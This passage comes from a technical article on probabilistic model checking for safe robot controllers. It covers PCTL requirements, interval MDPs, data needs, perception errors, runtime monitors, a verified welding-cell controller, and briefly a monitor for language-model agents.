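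So a robot may satisfy the 50-step collision formula and still end step 50 at full speed, a metre from a wall. Restarting the supervisor at step 51 may be too late, since the proof covered only the original initial state, and from the new one perhaps no policy can meet the limit. It is safer to require that the run end in a state where the robot can remain:

`P≥0.99 [ ¬collision U≤50 parked ]`

Here "parked" marks states in which the robot is at rest and nothing can hit it.

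### What counts as a failure

PCTL gives every state with the label "fail" the same weight. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) likewise defines risk as the probability of encountering any failure state. Suppose one policy scratches the paint in 1% of runs and another injures someone in 0.9%. If the label covers both kinds of event, both policies meet a limit of 1%, and the second counts as less risky.

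Separate limits solve this:

`P≤0.01 [ F scratch ] ∧ P≤0.0001 [ F injury ]`

The alternative is to assign each failure a penalty and minimise the expected total, but *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) points out that this does not limit the probability of failure. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 points and has a 5% risk of a crash. If the penalty for crashing is 100 points, the expected penalty is only 5, so the planner takes the shortcut. A larger penalty would make the planner reject this shortcut, but it could still accept the same risk for a more valuable one.

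A robot that never moves can also meet a pure avoidance requirement. The welding-cell formula with "until" repairs this by requiring the robot to finish its weld as well. Yin and colleagues call such a combination a reach-avoid task, and for a mobile robot it could read

`P≥0.95 [ ¬crash U≤100 target ]`

This version allows a crash after the robot reaches the target, though, while Yin and colleagues' requires the robot to avoid bad regions throughout.

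For a supervisor, the repair reduces freedom. The formula has to hold under every policy the supervisor allows, including one that waits forever. A supervisor that always permits waiting can't guarantee arrival, so at some point it must forbid waiting and force the robot to move. If the model includes a clock and labels a state "late" when time has run out, the requirement becomes

`P≤0.05 [ ¬target U≤100 ( crash ∨ late ) ]`

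where ∨ means "or". This has the form that Wu and colleagues' algorithm accepts.

The most serious omission is that the guarantee doesn't cover hazards nobody has labelled. Suppose that in the two-choice example, the supposedly harmless outcome of action b leaves the robot blocking a fire exit. The model includes this state with the correct probability, but nobody has labelled it as bad. With a threshold of 0.21, the supervisor allows only (b, d), so the robot blocks the exit in 60% of runs and reaches s2 in another 16%. The forbidden policy (a, d) would have gone wrong in only 24% of runs. The supervisor has therefore made the system more dangerous, even though the proof is still correct.

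### Where the formula and the threshold come from

Engineers usually derive requirements from a hazard analysis, a structured search for what could go wrong. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) followed this process for a robot that helps people get dressed. They began with 146 requirements in ordinary English and formalised them with NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), which translates a restricted form of English into temporal logic. Some requirements were split into several and others were duplicates, leaving 117. The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot.

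That expert also supplied the numbers, based on experience of running dressing experiments in the laboratory. The original text required the robot to detect possible collisions "with a high level of accuracy", which became a probability of at least 0.9. "Timely" became five time steps in one requirement and 30 seconds in another.

Synthesis can't determine whether 0.9 is high enough. If the robot detects each possible collision with probability 0.9 and a dressing session involves ten of them, it will miss at least one in 65% of sessions, assuming the misses are independent. A better way to set the threshold would be to start from the harm that people are willing to accept over the system's lifetime and divide it among the expected number of missions. Industrial safety standards can help, but someone still has to decide what is acceptable, and the people exposed to the risk may disagree with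 the engineer.

The model can also influence the choice of threshold. An engineer who asks for a limit of 0.1 in the two-choice example learns that no policy can do better than 0.16. The engineer can then improve the system or raise the threshold, which is easier. Recording the original figure and the reason for the change would at least let others judge the decision.

Requirements can also conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example from Singapore's driving handbooks. One rule advises drivers to leave a metre when passing a parked vehicle, and another prohibits crossing a double white line. A driver behind a badly parked car on a narrow road may have to break one of them.

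Automated checks can find some conflicts. In the dressing robot's requirements, FRET found a conflict between a rule that the robot immediately confirm an ambiguous command and two rules that it first use several ways of communicating with the user. Chakraborty and colleagues propose a new wording but do not report whether it removes the conflict. The check ignores probabilities. It treats something required 90% of the time as always required, so it can report a conflict between requirements that are compatible with their original probabilities.

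### How often people get the formula wrong

Engineers who know what they want may still write a formula that means something else. Most of the evidence comes from linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators such as "always" and "until" but no probabilities. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to translate English sentences into LTL. The students were wrong 47% of the time, and the researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods, 28% of the time.

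The most common mistake was to leave out "always". Without it, a rule such as "if someone is close, stop" applies only to the first moment of the run. Many participants, including about half of the students in one round, also misread "until" and thought that φ1 U φ2 could be true even if φ2 never happened. Under that reading, a robot that never crashes and never reaches its target would pass, so the formula would no longer rule out the motionless robot.

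Reading formulas is also difficult. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reports an experiment in which 62 people judged whether a specification would guarantee that a team won a simple game of capture the flag without running into its opponents. The specifications used signal temporal logic (STL), which applies operators similar to PCTL's to measurements over time. Participants chose from three answers and were right 45% of the time. They tended to approve specifications, so they did worst on those that allowed the team to lose. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher but were also overconfident. Replacing the formula with English text or a decision tree made no significant difference.

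In a follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), some participants actively explored a specification's consequences before judging it, with or without feedback. Overall accuracy was 65%, and these groups did not differ significantly from a group that had neither active exploration nor feedback.

Probabilities create further opportunities for error. Suppose a detector should report at least 90% of the intruders on a runway. These two formulas look similar:

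```
P≥0.9 [ G ( intruder → F≤10 detected ) ]
P≥1 [ G ( intruder → P≥0.9 [ F≤10 detected ] ) ]
```

The first formula uses PCTL\*, an extension of PCTL in which temporal operators can be nested directly. If intruders appear in only 5% of runs, a detector that never works satisfies this formula, because there is nothing to detect in the other 95%. The second formula applies the 90% requirement whenever there is an intruder, so a detector that never works fails it. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues chose where FRET places the probability partly to avoid this problem (*Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, 2025).

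The dressing robot's collision requirement contains a different error. FRET translated it as

`P≥1 [ G ( potential_collision → P≥0.9 [ collision_detected ] ) ]`

The inner part of the formula has no "next" or "eventually" operator. In any state, the label `collision_detected` is either true or false, so its probability there is 1 or 0. The threshold of 0.9 therefore has no effect, and the formula requires the robot to detect every potential collision. Replacing the inner part with `P≥0.9 [ X collision_detected ]`, which refers to the next step, would give the threshold an effect. Two experts, one on the robot and one on FRET, had checked every requirement, including this one.

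Language models can now do much of the translation. With help from other software, one of the small models in *LTLGuard* (2026) produced valid LTL 92.8% of the time, but the formula had the right meaning only 67.1% of the time. Models did better in the newer *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), where they handled most of the test requirements perfectly or nearly so. They still struggled with rules about permission and exclusion, and for one requirement they often reversed the "if" and the "then". In the welding cell, such a reversal would turn "if someone is close, the machines are stopped" into "if the machines are stopped, someone is close", and a cell whose machines never stop would satisfy the reversed rule.

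### The case for an explicit formula

Defenders of formal methods can reply that all these gaps exist without a formula too, and that writing one makes them visible. An engineer who trains a robot with rewards also has to decide which events count and how much risk is acceptable, but those decisions may be hidden in the size of a penalty. An engineer who writes a formula has to state the events, horizon and threshold, so other people can object to them. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues see this as a second use of formal methods, alongside proof, because thinking formally about a design exposes doubtful assumptions and conflicting requirements early.

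The dressing robot example supports this argument. To formalise the requirements, the team had to decide what "timely" meant, and the process revealed that the robot's initial state was underspecified. The misplaced threshold also supports it, because anyone who knows the logic can find the error in the published formula, whereas "a high level of accuracy" would have been too vague to check.

But an explicit formula helps only if someone understands it. Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable, and none had tested this on anyone but the papers' authors. Their own experiment suggests that many readers would approve a faulty specification.

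Checking a formula with examples and automated tests is probably more reliable than only reading it. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a debugger that generates example behaviours for a formula, so that users can see whether it permits something they did not intend. The researchers who used it there found it useful for correcting their own formulas, even though they have backgrounds in logic. Mavridou and colleagues tested FRET's translations on randomly generated Markov chains, comparing PRISM's answer with one they computed separately. The tests revealed a subtle error in their formulas, which imposed no constraint if a mode of operation never ended.

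These methods only compare a formula with an intention someone has already expressed. They would not have revealed the blocked fire exit, because nobody had thought to write a requirement about it. Finding such hazards depends on the hazard analysis and the people who take part in it.

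## What happens to the guarantee when the model is wrong?

The probabilities in a model are usually estimates, and a small error in them can invalidate the guarantee. In the two-choice example, the policy (b, d) has a risk of 0.16, which is within a limit of 0.21. If the true probabilities of reaching s1 and then s2 are both 0.46 instead of 0.4, the risk is 0.2116, which exceeds the limit even though the proof contains no mistake.

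If the engineer knows only that both probabilities lie between 0.35 and 0.45, the risk is at most 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025, so the limit holds for any values in that range. An inexact model can therefore still support a guarantee if the calculation covers every model that the evidence allows.

### Intervals instead of exact probabilities

An *interval MDP* gives each transition probability a lower and an upper limit instead of a single value. Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, require the lower limits for each action to add up to at most 1 and the upper limits to at least 1, so that at least one probability distribution fits within them. *Robust MDPs* are more general because they also allow sets of distributions that separate intervals can't describe.

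The analysis imagines an opponent who, after each action, picks the least favourable probabilities that fit the intervals. For a bounded requirement such as F≤k bad, the backward recursion becomes

`x(i, s) = max over a of  max over t of  Σ t(s′) · x(i−1, s′)`

where t ranges over all the distributions that fit the intervals for action a in state s. This version checks a supervisor. To find a single safe policy, the algorithm minimises over actions but still maximises over t.

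The inner maximum is easy to compute. The algorithm assigns each next state its lower probability limit, then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the riskiest state and respecting the upper limits. Suppose an action leads to a crash with probability 0.01 to 0.05, to a tight spot with probability 0.1 to 0.3, and to safety with probability 0.7 to 0.85. From the tight spot, the risk of a later crash is 0.3. The lower limits add up to 0.81. Of the remaining 0.19, 0.04 goes to the crash and 0.15 to the tight spot, so the worst-case risk is 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.125.

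A guarantee that must hold for more models leaves the system less freedom. With exact probabilities and a threshold of 0.25, the supervisor for the two-choice example only has to forbid c. If every probability could be off by up to 0.05, taking a and then d could have a risk of 0.65 × 0.45 = 0.2925, which is above the threshold, so the supervisor must forbid a as well. Huynh and colleagues designed their optimisation method for this setting. It looks for the supervisor that allows the most actions while keeping the risk within the threshold for every model covered.

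The opponent can choose differently at every step, so the guarantee also covers probabilities that drift within their intervals. But the analysis is too pessimistic if the unknown values are linked. If the two probabilities behind (b, d) always add up to 0.8, the risk cannot exceed 0.16, yet the interval calculation gives 0.2025.

Probability intervals that include zero complicate verification when a requirement has no time limit. These intervals are common in practice because an outcome that never occurred in the data may still be possible. For example, a robot might leave a waiting state with a probability between 0 and 0.1 at each step. With any fixed positive probability it is certain to leave eventually, but with probability zero it stays forever. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) show in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* that standard verification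 techniques carry over to interval MDPs, but that intervals including zero make the problem resemble a game and require a special kind of automaton.

### How much data does an interval need?

An engineer can estimate a transition probability by repeating an action n times and counting how often the outcome occurs. If the trials are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed frequency p̂ is far from the true probability p:

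`Pr( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)`

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for n gives n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). Estimating one probability to within 0.05 with 99% confidence (ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01) therefore requires at least ln(200)/0.005, or 1,060 trials.

A model has many transition probabilities, and all their intervals must be correct at once. With m unknown probabilities, dividing δ by m is enough, and the number of trials needed for each probability grows only logarithmically with m.

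| Goal | Trials per probability |
|---|---|
| One probability within 0.05, 99% confidence | 1,060 |
| One probability within 0.05, 99.99% confidence | 1,981 |
| 1,000 probabilities within 0.05, 99% confidence in all of them | 2,442 |
| One probability within 0.005, 99% confidence | 105,967 |

Estimating all 1,000 probabilities takes about 2.4 million trials. The system also has to reach a state before anyone can collect data there. Checking (b, d) requires 1,199 trials of each action, but only 40% of runs that start with b reach s1, so the check takes about 3,000 runs. If both observed frequencies are 0.4, the engineer can state with 99% confidence that the risk is at most 0.2025.

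In this guarantee, the 0.2025 refers to what happens when the system runs, while the 99% refers to the data. If the engineer collected new data many times, at most one attempt in a hundred would give a wrong interval, and in those cases the true risk could be anything. 99% confidence is therefore too low for a risk limit of 0.1%, because the bound may be ten times as likely to be wrong as the system is to fail. The table shows that raising the confidence has little downside.

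Estimating probabilities precisely takes a lot of data, and precision is needed over long horizons because errors can add up at every step. For the risk of collision over 50 steps to stay within 1%, the risk per step must be about 0.02% or less. Showing this with 99% confidence takes about 23,000 steps without a collision, assuming the risk is the same at each step.

An engineer could bound the collision risk of a single fixed controller without a model, by running the system. If 459 independent runs of 50 steps end without a collision, the risk of a collision within 50 steps is at most 1%, with 99% confidence. A supervisor allows too many policies to test one by one, so its guarantee has to come from a model.

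The confidence level also depends on using the data only once. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) use data to estimate the states from which a system can stay in a given region for N steps with high probability, and the actions that keep it there. They assume that each transition probability is a weighted sum of known features, so data from one state help estimate the transitions from others. Their theorem requires independent data for each step of the recursion and a region chosen in advance. They warn that the theorem does not cover reusing the data to search for the region or to keep updating a shield.

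Reuse is a problem because a search tends to select options that look safe by chance. If an engineer compares 50 options, each with an independent 99% interval, the chance that at least one interval is wrong can be about 40%.

### From continuous motion to a finite model

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, but an MDP has finitely many states, so modelers usually divide the space into cells and treat each cell as one state. The probability of moving from one cell to another depends on where in the first cell the robot starts, so the model uses an interval from the lowest such probability to the highest.

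Suppose a vehicle moves forward one metre at each step, with an error spread evenly between −0.5 and +0.5 metres. It lands between 1 and 2 metres with probability 0.5 if it starts at position 0, and with probability 1 if it starts at 0.5 metres. The probability interval for this move is 0.5 to 1 if the starting cell covers the whole first metre, but narrows to 0.5 to 0.6 if the cell covers only the first ten centimetres.

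Yin and colleagues describe how to translate controllers computed for such a finite model back to the original system. The guarantee carries over if the model's probability intervals contain all the probabilities the real system can produce. Smaller cells give tighter intervals, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ten divisions per dimension give 100 cells in two dimensions and a million in six.

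With known equations of motion, an engineer can calculate these intervals. Zhang and Soudjani consider systems with unknown equations and estimate the transition probabilities from observed pairs of a state X and the next state Y:

`f(y | x) ≈ Σ K(x − Xᵢ) · K(y − Yᵢ) / Σ K(x − Xᵢ)`

Here f is the probability density of landing at y after starting at x, and K is a bell-shaped curve. Observations that started near x count most, and each spreads its weight around the point where it ended. Integrating the density over a target cell gives the transition probability from x, and the lowest and highest values of that probability across the starting cell give the interval.

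The method is *non-parametric*, so it assumes no particular form for the random disturbances. It even allows Cauchy noise, which produces extreme values so often that it has no mean. However, it assumes the density is smooth, with limits on its second and third derivatives, and the algorithm needs rough values for some of these limits to choose the cell size. The samples must be independent, with starting states spread evenly over the region of interest. For a robot working beside people, collecting such data would mean starting it in dangerous states too.

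Zhang and Soudjani prove that, with high probability, the error in the computed probability of meeting the requirement is asymptotically at most

`T · δ · B · V  +  T · N · ε`

The first term comes from dividing the space into cells and the second from estimating probabilities. T is the number of steps, δ the cell size, N the number of cells, and ε the largest error in any transition probability. B limits how quickly the density changes with the starting state, and V is the volume of the region in the requirement. In d dimensions, ε shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(3+d)) as the number of samples n grows. Halving ε takes 32 times as much data in two dimensions and 512 times as much in six, whereas halving the error by counting outcomes in a known finite model takes only four times as much.

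Unlike Hoeffding's inequality, this result holds only in the limit of large n, because the proof drops terms that become negligible. The intervals also cover only the variation within a cell. Zhang and Soudjani do not widen them for sampling error, so a true probability can lie outside its interval. The theorem shows that the method approaches the right answer as n grows, but does not guarantee the result from any particular dataset. The proof uses the most favourable probabilities in each interval, though the same steps should work for the least favourable ones, which matter for safety.

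Zhang and Soudjani tested the method on simulated systems with known equations so that they could compare its results with the correct ones. One system was a two-variable switch that had to reach a target region without first entering a forbidden one. With a horizon of five steps, the error fell as the number of samples rose from 20,000 to 100,000. At 100,000 samples, the largest error grew with the horizon, as the theorem predicts. The method also had much smaller errors than one based on counting outcomes, but the comparison probably overstates the advantage because the counting method used Chebyshev's inequality, which gives wider intervals than Hoeffding's (±0.22 rather than ±0.14 for 100 samples and 95% confidence).

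### When a neural network supplies the observations

Many autonomous systems use a neural network to interpret camera or other sensor data. No one can derive the network's error probabilities from first principles, so they have to be estimated from tests.

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) includes the perception network's errors in the model. In its main example, a robot travels between waypoints and may meet another moving robot. The network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to wait or move on. On 49,000 test examples, the network recognised 5,088 of 5,621 collision courses (91%) and 33,666 of 43,379 harmless encounters (78%).

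The model tracks both the true situation k and the network's prediction k̂. When the situation changes to k′, the model multiplies the probability of that change by the measured frequency of each prediction:

`Pr(k′ and k̂′) = Pr(k′) · p(k′, k̂′)`

The controller's choice may depend on k̂ but not on k. The frequencies p play the same role as the observation function in a POMDP. Calinescu and colleagues use a Markov chain with adjustable parameters rather than a POMDP because the available POMDP tools could not handle their combinations of requirements.

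Each prediction also goes through a check while the system runs, such as whether the network's confidence is at least 0.8. For harmless encounters, the network was right 95% of the time when its prediction passed this check and 50% when it did not. The controller can therefore respond to the same prediction differently depending on whether it passed.

To include the check, the paper's formula divides each count by all examples of the same true class. The probability that a collision course is recognised by the network and passes the check is then 2,302/5,621, or 0.41. The paper's worked example instead divides by only the collision courses that passed the check and gets 0.93. The formula is right, because the probabilities in the worked example add up to 2 for each class instead of 1.

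The method treats the measured frequencies as exact, which would be justified only with unlimited test data. With 5,621 examples, by Hoeffding's inequality, the true recognition rate is within about two percentage points of the measured 91%, at 99% confidence.

A more serious problem is that the model treats the robot's detection errors as independent from one image to the next. If a detector misses a person in 5% of images and the misses are independent, the probability of missing the person in three images in a row is 0.0125%. If fog causes the misses, that probability could be close to 5%.

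Averages can also hide differences between situations. Suppose a detector recognises 99% of obstacles at 10 metres but only 80% at 20 metres. A model that treats the whole range as one cell might use 90%, which is too optimistic for a car that has to start braking at 20 metres. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) use confidence intervals to account for the limited number of samples and logistic regression to estimate how detection varies within a cell. They prove that, with high probability, the resulting interval MDP does not overestimate the safety of the real system. In simulated tests of automatic braking, their estimates were conservative, unlike those of simpler methods.

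Error rates also depend on weather and lighting, so *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) estimates separate error probabilities for each environmental condition. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) covers networks that estimate quantities such as position, and uses conformal prediction to bound the size of their errors from held-out examples. With 999 examples, there is at least a 99% probability that the next error will be no larger than the tenth-largest error among them, provided the next example comes from the same source as the others.

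### When the environment changes

None of these methods protects against a change that makes the test data unrepresentative. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a vision system trained in summer that has to work in winter, when snow has changed the landscape. They suggest adding a monitor that reruns the synthesis with new data when conditions change.

Fan and Lin (2025) built such a monitor for the same kind of robot in *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*. In their introductory example, the network at first misses 4.8% of collision courses, and the modelled chance of completing a step without a collision is 93.51%. After the environment changes, the network misses 92.3% of them, and the modelled chance falls to 78.78%.

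Both figures can be reproduced exactly from the published error rates by assuming that the model contains a mistake. After the robot waits, the model apparently still marks it as being on a collision course, and then counts a collision when it moves on, even if the other robot has gone. The code printed by Calinescu and colleagues has the same feature. Without this feature, the chance of avoiding a collision would be 98.7% before the change and 79.1% after it. Intervals around the error rates would not have revealed the mistake, because they account for uncertainty in the numbers, not errors in the model's structure. They would also not reveal that a model of a human operator leaves out something people do, or that the formula omits a hazard.

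Fan and Lin's monitor measures the network's accuracy on the latest 1,000 examples and signals a change if accuracy falls below 90% or the robot no longer meets its requirements. The system then retrains the network, measures its errors again and computes a new controller. A second copy of the software does this work while the first keeps the robot moving.

The method was tested in simulations of about 150,000 steps, which started with a network trained on deliberately unrepresentative data. Encounters varied widely from the start in one environment and drifted over time in the other.

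| | Accuracy, varied | No collision, varied | Accuracy, drifting | No collision, drifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With monitor and repair | 85.9% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 91.3% |
| Without repair | 68.6% | 78.6% | 70.6% | 82.5% |
| Random predictions | 50.1% | 81.2% | 50.0% | 84.1% |

The repaired system met the requirement of 90% on average, while the unrepaired network was less safe than random guessing. But overall accuracy is a poor measure for triggering an alarm. Average accuracy stayed below 90% even with repair, so the monitor probably signalled a change at many of its checks. In the original test data, a network that always predicted "no collision" would have been 91.6% accurate and missed every collision. Monitoring missed collisions separately would be better, although this is difficult because nobody learns whether a robot that waited would have collided.

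Small changes also take longer to detect. Suppose a monitor in the two-choice example tracks a probability that should lie between 0.35 and 0.45. If the probability rises to 0.6, it typically takes about 118 observations to show with 99% confidence that it has left the interval. If it rises only to 0.5, it takes about 1,060. If both probabilities have reached 0.5, (b, d) already has a risk of 0.25.

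The system can do a lot of damage before the monitor reacts. Fan and Lin's monitor checks every 1,250 steps. At the error rates in their introductory example, the robot would collide on about one step in five, or roughly 260 times between checks.

Repairing a system does not automatically restore its guarantee. Fan and Lin add recorded prediction errors to the data they use to measure the new network's error rates. This helps the network learn from its mistakes, but the data are no longer a representative sample of what the robot will meet, so the new error rates may also be wrong.

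During the repair, the robot continues to use the old network and controller, and it keeps them if the new network is less than 80% accurate. A more cautious system could ignore the network and wait whenever another robot is nearby. This would remove the risk of collision if the model is correct, but with Calinescu and colleagues' travel times, an average step would take about 30 time units, twice Fan and Lin's limit of 15.

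## What has been built with these methods?

The developers of the welding-cell controller took it from a list of hazards to running software. Gleirscher and Calinescu began in 2020 with calculations on a model. In *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022), they and their colleagues turned a computed controller into code and ran it in a digital twin, a detailed simulation that exchanges the same messages as the real equipment. The pandemic kept them out of the laboratory that houses a replica of the cell, so they did not test the controller on physical machines.

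### From a list of hazards to an MDP

Three of the seven events in the safety analysis are accidents, such as the robot arm hitting the operator or sparks burning someone's skin. The other four are situations that can lead to an accident, such as the operator and the robot using the workbench at the same time. For each of these four, the analysis prescribes a response and a condition for resuming work. For example, if someone is close to the welding spot while the machines are running, the controller must switch off the welder and stop the robot, and may restart them only after the person has left.

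A tool called YAP, which Gleirscher developed, turns each event into a small state machine. For the person near the welder, it works like this:

1. The range finder reports someone close, and the hazard becomes active.
2. The controller switches the cell to a safer mode, changes what the machines are doing and signals the person to leave.
3. The person leaves, and the hazard counts as mitigated.
4. The controller ends the warning, relaxes the safety mode and resumes work. The hazard is inactive again.

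In the second step, the controller could turn everything off, leave the machines powered but idle, or let the operator guide the arm by hand. These options are actions in the MDP, and the engineers scored each one for disruption, effort and nuisance to the operator. They also ranked the safety modes by risk so that no response moves the cell into a riskier mode.

YAP writes all this as commands for the model checker PRISM, which expands them into an MDP. The 2020 model had 322 states with one event and 21,670 with all seven. Each synthesis took less than a minute.

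### Choosing a controller

PRISM first checks that each hazard can occur in the model and that the process cannot get stuck before the end of a production cycle. Without the hazard check, a safety requirement could hold merely because the danger never arises in the model.

The engineers can then set PCTL constraints, for example that a production cycle is free of accidents with a probability above p, or that the controller brings any active hazard under control with a probability above p. Among the controllers that satisfy these constraints, the tools search for those with the best scores for productivity, nuisance and risk. The scores are totals accumulated over a run, called rewards, and expressing them requires an extension of PCTL.

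In the 2020 version, the choice of objective had a large effect on safety. For the model with all seven events, Gleirscher and Calinescu computed the probability that the cell would become safe again without an accident, starting from each state with an active hazard that a policy could reach. Under a policy chosen for how well it used the controller, this probability was 100% for every such state. Under a policy chosen for productivity, it averaged 72%, and an accident was certain from at least one state.

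The 100% figure is weaker than it looks because a policy in this MDP chooses the actions of the operator and the machines as well as those of the controller, so the optimiser can pick a cooperative operator. Gleirscher and Calinescu acknowledge that the guarantee depends on these choices, and argue that trained operators make mistakes but do not act maliciously. A guarantee against every possible operator would require treating the operator as an opponent in a game, which they leave for future work.

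The 2022 version replaces the operator's and machines' free choices with random ones, so the result is an average over an assumed pattern of behaviour. It also lets the controller act after every event, before the operator or machines can act. A second tool, EvoChecker, uses an evolutionary search that varies the settings of candidate controllers, has each one model-checked and keeps the best. In the reported search, the only hard constraint was that the process must never get stuck early, and risk was one of the quantities to minimise, with no upper limit. An engineer who sets a limit should check the final controller against it separately, because EvoChecker relaxes the constraints if it finds no controller that meets them.

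### How much safer, and at what cost?

Gleirscher and colleagues repeated the accident calculation for three hazards, with and without a controller:

| Probability of becoming safe without an accident | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a controller | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| With a controller | 63% | 97% | 100% |

The controller lowers the average chance of an accident from 13% to 3%, which the team describes as 77% fewer accidents. But this average weights every hazardous state equally, however rarely the cell enters it, so 3% is not the risk of a production cycle, and a factory may not see a 77% reduction. The highest chance of an accident stayed at 37% with the controller. All of these numbers are based on guesses, because the team had no accident data and could not collect any from the replica.

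How much productivity falls depends on whether the controller stops the machines, limits the force of the robot's movements, or adjusts the robot's speed to its distance from the person. The results below come from the older kind of model.

| Person at the workbench | Person inside the cell | Productivity | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| no controller | no controller | 64.19 | 291 |
| stop | stop | 37.06 | 0 |
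| limit force | stop | 44.75 | 9 |
| stop | limit force | 46.26 | 49 |
| stop | adjust speed | 48.15 | 59 |
| limit force | limit force | 49.90 | 58 |
| limit force | adjust speed | 51.42 | 68 |

The controller in the third row looks like the best compromise. Compared with always stopping, it raises productivity by a fifth and adds only 9 points of risk, whereas the controller in the fourth row gains another 3% but has more than five times the risk score. The most productive controller produces 20% less than an unprotected cell (the paper says 25%, but its figures give 20%).

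The risk scores are sums of numbers that the engineers assigned to actions, so nobody can convert them into a chance of injury. Accidents can happen even when the score is 0, because the range finder can miss someone.

### From policy to running software

The computed policy is a long table of states and actions. The team translated the controller's part of it into a program for the digital twin. Translation can introduce errors that the proof does not cover, so they tested the program against the original requirements. They rewrote these requirements without probabilities so that software could check them on recorded runs.

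In the test scenario, an operator reaches across the workbench and then walks up to the welder, with random pauses. The program passed all 100 tests. It detected each reported hazard within the required 0.25 milliseconds, and its slowest response took about 40 milliseconds to compute. That is fast compared with a walking person, which supports the model's assumption that the controller always acts first, although a real arm also needs time to stop.

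If the tests were a fair sample of what happens in the cell, 100 passes would give 99% confidence that the program fails in at most 4.5% of such runs. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 4,600 passes. The detection requirement also covers only the response to the sensor's output, so a controller that reacts perfectly to the range finder passes even if the range finder fails to detect someone.

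The most informative test put two operators in the scenario, which the controller was not designed for. One reached across the workbench while the other walked to the welder. The controller handled the first operator correctly but did not respond to the second, who stood beside a running welder without any warning. The engineers had assumed that only one operator would be present, so the workbench and welder hazards could never be active together. Assumptions like this reduced the model from 27 possible combinations of three hazards with three phases each to 15. But the generated code relies on the same assumption, so it detects someone near the welder only when the workbench hazard is not active. Gleirscher and colleagues say that a cell with several operators would need a revised risk analysis and model.

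### When the person's intent is hidden

In the welding-cell model, the operator's next move is random. Zhang, Wu and Lin, who developed the POMDP supervisors, instead made the person's intent the hidden state in their studies of human–robot collaboration, so the robot has to infer it from what it observes.

Suppose a person is about to reach for one of two parts, each equally likely, and a robot must take the other. The robot can see where the person glances, and each glance has a 0.8 probability of being at the part the person will take, independently of the other glances. If the robot moves after one glance, it reaches for the same part as the person with probability 0.2. A supervisor could meet a limit of 0.1 by making the robot watch two glances at a time until both are at the same part, and then letting it reach only for the other part. Both glances in a pair are correct with probability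 0.64 and both are misleading with probability 0.04. The robot therefore reaches for the same part as the person with probability 0.04/0.68, or about 0.06, which meets the limit even though the robot is still uncertain of the person's intent.

The 0.8 is the weak point, because people differ and change their habits once they know how a robot reacts to them. A bound computed from one group's glances may not hold for the next operator.

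### What a proof contributes to a safety standard

The safety modes in the welding-cell model come from ISO/TS 15066 (2016), a specification for collaborative robots from the International Organization for Standardization. The papers also refer to the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots generally. A manufacturer would need to use the editions in force at the time.

A PCTL proof helps most with the control logic. Each row of the hazard analysis contains a requirement for the controller, and a model checker can confirm that the controller meets it in every state of the model, including combinations of events that a tester might never try. The engineer can trace a line of generated code back through the model to the hazard that required it. The model checker's calculations also let the engineer compare several permitted responses, as in the productivity table, and justify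 the choice with numbers.

Much of what the standards require lies outside the model. ISO/TS 15066 describes a mode that limits how hard a robot may hit a person, with different limits for different parts of the body. The MDP represents this mode as one value of a variable, and the proof assumes that the robot stays within the force limits in that mode. Someone has to measure whether it does. The same goes for stopping distances, the reliability of the sensors and the hardware that runs the controller. Because the probabilities here are guesses, an assessor would also want to know how far off they could be before the requirement fails.

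The papers claim less than certification, which is an assessor's decision about a particular product and its intended use. Gleirscher and Calinescu write that their results "can contribute evidence" to an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. The proof would support one step of that argument, alongside hardware tests, measurements and the hazard analysis.

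Changes to the system are another difficulty. If the factory lets a second person into the cell, the old proof still holds for the old model, but that model no longer describes the workplace. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) list certification over a system's whole lifetime as an open research problem for machines that contain large neural networks. They also point out that a verified property of a neural network gives practical assurance only when someone has connected it to the requirements of the whole system.

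### Language-model agents

Since 2025, researchers have also applied probabilistic model checking to agents in which a language model chooses which tools to use. Nobody can specify the transition probabilities of such an agent in advance, so monitors estimate them from its behaviour.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) presents a monitor that learns an MDP while the agent works. Its example is an agent that repairs software bugs. A developer has to define the states by hand as stages of the repair, such as "collect information" or "try to fix the bug". The actions are calls to the agent's 14 tools, and the probabilities are the observed frequencies of each outcome. After updates to the MDP, the monitor uses the model checker Storm to recompute quantities such as the highest probability of success, and it can raise an alarm. The paper is a proof of concept and reports no measurements of how well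 the alarms work.

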